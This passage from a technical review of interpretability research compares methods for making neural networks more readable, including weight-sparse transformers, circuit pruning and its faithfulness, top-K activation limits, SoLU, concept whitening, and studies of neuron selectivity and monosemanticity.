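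These examples are stronger evidence of readability than circuit size alone, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure. But Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for this detailed analysis because the circuits looked simple, and each task took a researcher about a day. Only some of the units had the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

### What sparsity costs

Despite the 16-fold difference, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of comparable ability, according to Gao and colleagues. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense matrix multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

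The two models in the equal-loss comparison differ in size, so the comparison also cannot show that sparsity has no effect on loss. At a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser increased its loss and made its circuits smaller. For this method, training on the task alone therefore favours more connections than the most readable models have.

Some of the higher loss may come from the training method. Gao and colleagues report that many neurons stop activating during training, and they suspect that the method explores possible sets of connections inefficiently. A better optimiser might reach a lower loss with equally sparse weights. However, they also found that training sparse models on more text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger.

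Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved the trade-off, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. A larger network has more possible places for the same number of connections, so it can represent more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections on average. Similarly, in the toy models, adding dimensions reduced the pressure on features to share them.

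Gao and colleagues have so far found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though less so than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that their networks are still too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, while a large sparse autoencoder can have millions of directions.

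*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the team, describes having to train a new model as a drawback that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. Setting weights to exactly zero guarantees that most units do not interact, so the weak, spurious connections that Olah and colleagues studied cannot link them.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They then changed a unit in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with a different concept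 had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that a dense model can represent the same concept as a sparse one, but along a direction that does not match any single coordinate.

### Whether the small circuits are faithful

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the original model does it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two language tasks. On a third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

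Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence that began with a man's name and "when" after one that began with a woman's name. The method still found a circuit of about 30 units with an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 units for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". The original model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

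Some units also changed their role after pruning. In one circuit, a unit helped identify questions, but in the intact model it did not distinguish questions from statements. In another test, Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences that mentioned one man and one woman. Many of the resulting circuits predicted the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender, although the intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in such sentences.

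These results weaken the evidence from circuit size but do not refute the claim that sparse training helps. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a better method. Drori also set the deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Setting units to zero usually gives smaller circuits. Freezing them might have given more faithful circuits, but larger ones, with about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

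### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by leaving the model intact except for one weight. They ask whether a short rule can predict when that weight matters. The test has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
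2. Show these places to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short Python functions. Each function looks at a token and its neighbours and returns true or false.
3. Choose the function that best predicts where the weight matters.
4. Test that function on ten new samples of text.

To score a function $f$, they compare the loss of the intact model, $L_0$, with the loss when the weight is always zero, $L_\varnothing$. They also measure $L_f$, the loss when the weight is present only where the function returns true. The function's recovery is

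$$1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They then do the same with the weight present only where the function returns false, and call the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and the rule passes if its score is at least 0.75.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, so the rule passes. A rule that applied everywhere would have perfect recovery, so the test also rejects any rule that applies to more than half of the text. A random rule that applies to half the text would score about 0.5.

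| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass robustly on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, counting the zeros as understood would bring the total above 99% and make the test almost meaningless. The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model had more than six times the share of robustly interpretable weights.

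Most of the surviving weights still failed, probably for several reasons. Many weights have so little effect on the loss that random variation hides any pattern. Weights with larger effects did better, but only about a quarter of these in the sparse models passed the robust test, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

The rules are also too simple to describe some weights. A rule can use nearby tokens, but not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the eight tokens before it. Other weights may have a clear role that depends on more distant text, and the test cannot distinguish them from weights with no simple role.

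Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the choice of language model, but the four models always ranked in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates. A weight that passes is still only partly understood, because the rule describes when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

Examining a neuron's weights can reveal distinctions that are not apparent from its activations. One neuron in the Python model appears to respond to numbers in general, but the rules for its nine non-zero incoming weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. A neuron in a dense network can have thousands of incoming weights, which would make this analysis much harder even if every weight had a simple role.

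### Limiting how many neurons are active

Developers can also constrain the activations and leave the weights dense. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories and kept only the $K$ largest activations in each MLP layer for each token. Each MLP layer in their main model had 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 could be active for any one token.

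A language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. Using only the description, the language model then had to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons in each MLP layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
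| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Extra width alone made little difference to the score, so most of the improvement came from the limit on activations. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. At a fixed width, allowing more neurons to be active lowered the loss, the same trade-off Gao and colleagues found for weights.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted their losses with the formula

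$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in each MLP layer divided by the width of the residual stream. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%. Making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels this increase. These are small models of simple text, so the formula may not hold for larger ones, but here a moderate increase in size was enough to pay for much sparser activations.

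They also trained a narrower, dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. This is direct evidence that polysemantic neurons can appear when a layer has to reproduce the computation of a wider one, as the toy models of superposition predict.

In Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a softer constraint. They replaced a transformer's usual activation function with

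$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where $x$ is the list of values entering the layer's neurons. The softmax gives each neuron a positive share that depends exponentially on its value, and the shares add up to 1. Neurons therefore compete, and the largest values suppress the others.

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, and one is a rotated version of the other. The function turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A signal on one neuron stays almost unchanged, while the same signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This creates pressure during training to place important features on individual neurons.

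In randomised and blinded tests, people could quickly find a plausible meaning for significantly more neurons in these models than in ordinary ones. The models performed about as well as ordinary ones, but the Anthropic researchers found signs that the new function made some features easier to read by hiding others.

In the example, the spread-out signal shrinks but does not disappear, and a later layer can make it four times larger again. Someone who examined only the strongest activations would miss it. Korznikov and colleagues make the same objection and use it to justify setting all but the largest activations to exactly zero. If the hidden features matter for the loss, equal performance does not show that a fully readable model would do as well, because the model may still be using weak signals that the pressure was meant to remove.

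### Rotating a layer onto chosen concepts

None of these methods specifies which concepts the network should use. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) choose the concepts in advance, such as beds or aeroplanes, and collect example images of each. They then replace one of an image classifier's normalisation layers with a layer that works in two stages.

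It first *whitens* the activations, which means that it makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Their covariance matrix is then the identity matrix $I$. Rotating whitened activations with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves them whitened, because

$$Q^{T} I\, Q = I.$$

Whitening therefore leaves the choice of axes open. Chen and colleagues rotate the layer so that pictures of beds have their highest activations along one axis, pictures of aeroplanes along another, and so on. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the rotation, so the network can adapt to the new axes, unlike the frozen layers that Brown and colleagues rotated.

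The classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones, even though training had lined up the chosen concepts with the axes. This supports the indifference claim for those concepts. But a layer can have hundreds of axes, and the method gives meaning only to those for which someone has supplied examples. An axis that responds most strongly to beds may also respond to other things.

### Whether selective neurons help or hurt

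Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested the cost of a preference in both directions. They measured how strongly each neuron in an image classifier favoured one class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others, its selectivity is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

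A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added a loss term that could reward or penalise selectivity, and varied its strength.

Reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 had no effect on test accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

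Ordinary training had therefore produced more selectivity than these networks needed, but increasing it further harmed them. This is evidence against the idea that good classifiers depend on neurons devoted to single classes. It is weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons, because classes are not the only concepts. A neuron that responds only to wheels is monosemantic, but it has low selectivity if the classes include cars, lorries and buses. Forcing it to favour one of these classes could make the network worse without making the neuron easier to understand. Test accuracy can also change for reasons largely unrelated to the training loss.

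Researchers also disagree about language models. Wang and colleagues concluded, partly from comparing models of different sizes, that reducing monosemanticity improves performance. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) challenges that conclusion. By an indirect measure based on each neuron's bias and incoming weights, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size in GPT-2 models either.

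They argue that comparisons within one model are more reliable. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. After this training, the same indirect measure rose in the earlier layers of three sizes of GPT-2. In Llama 2, the activations for different inputs also became more different from one another.

They then added a penalty to the training of Llama models to make the activations less correlated:

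$$\lVert zz^{T} - I \rVert^2,$$

where $zz^{T}$ is the correlation matrix of the activations. The penalty improved the results of preference training, which Yan and colleagues take as a reason to encourage monosemanticity.

However, this penalty is a sum of squared entries, so, like weight decay, it does not depend on the neuron axes. A model could minimise it with one concept on each neuron or with every concept spread over all the neurons.

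Yan and colleagues also report that the penalty made activations sparser, but they measured sparsity by the variance across neurons, which can be higher when more neurons are active. For example, the activations (2, 0, 0, 0) have a variance of 0.75, while (1, 1, −1, −1), a vector of the same length with every neuron active, has a variance of 1. Their results may show that less correlated activations help with preference training, but they do not show that neurons dedicated to single concepts help.
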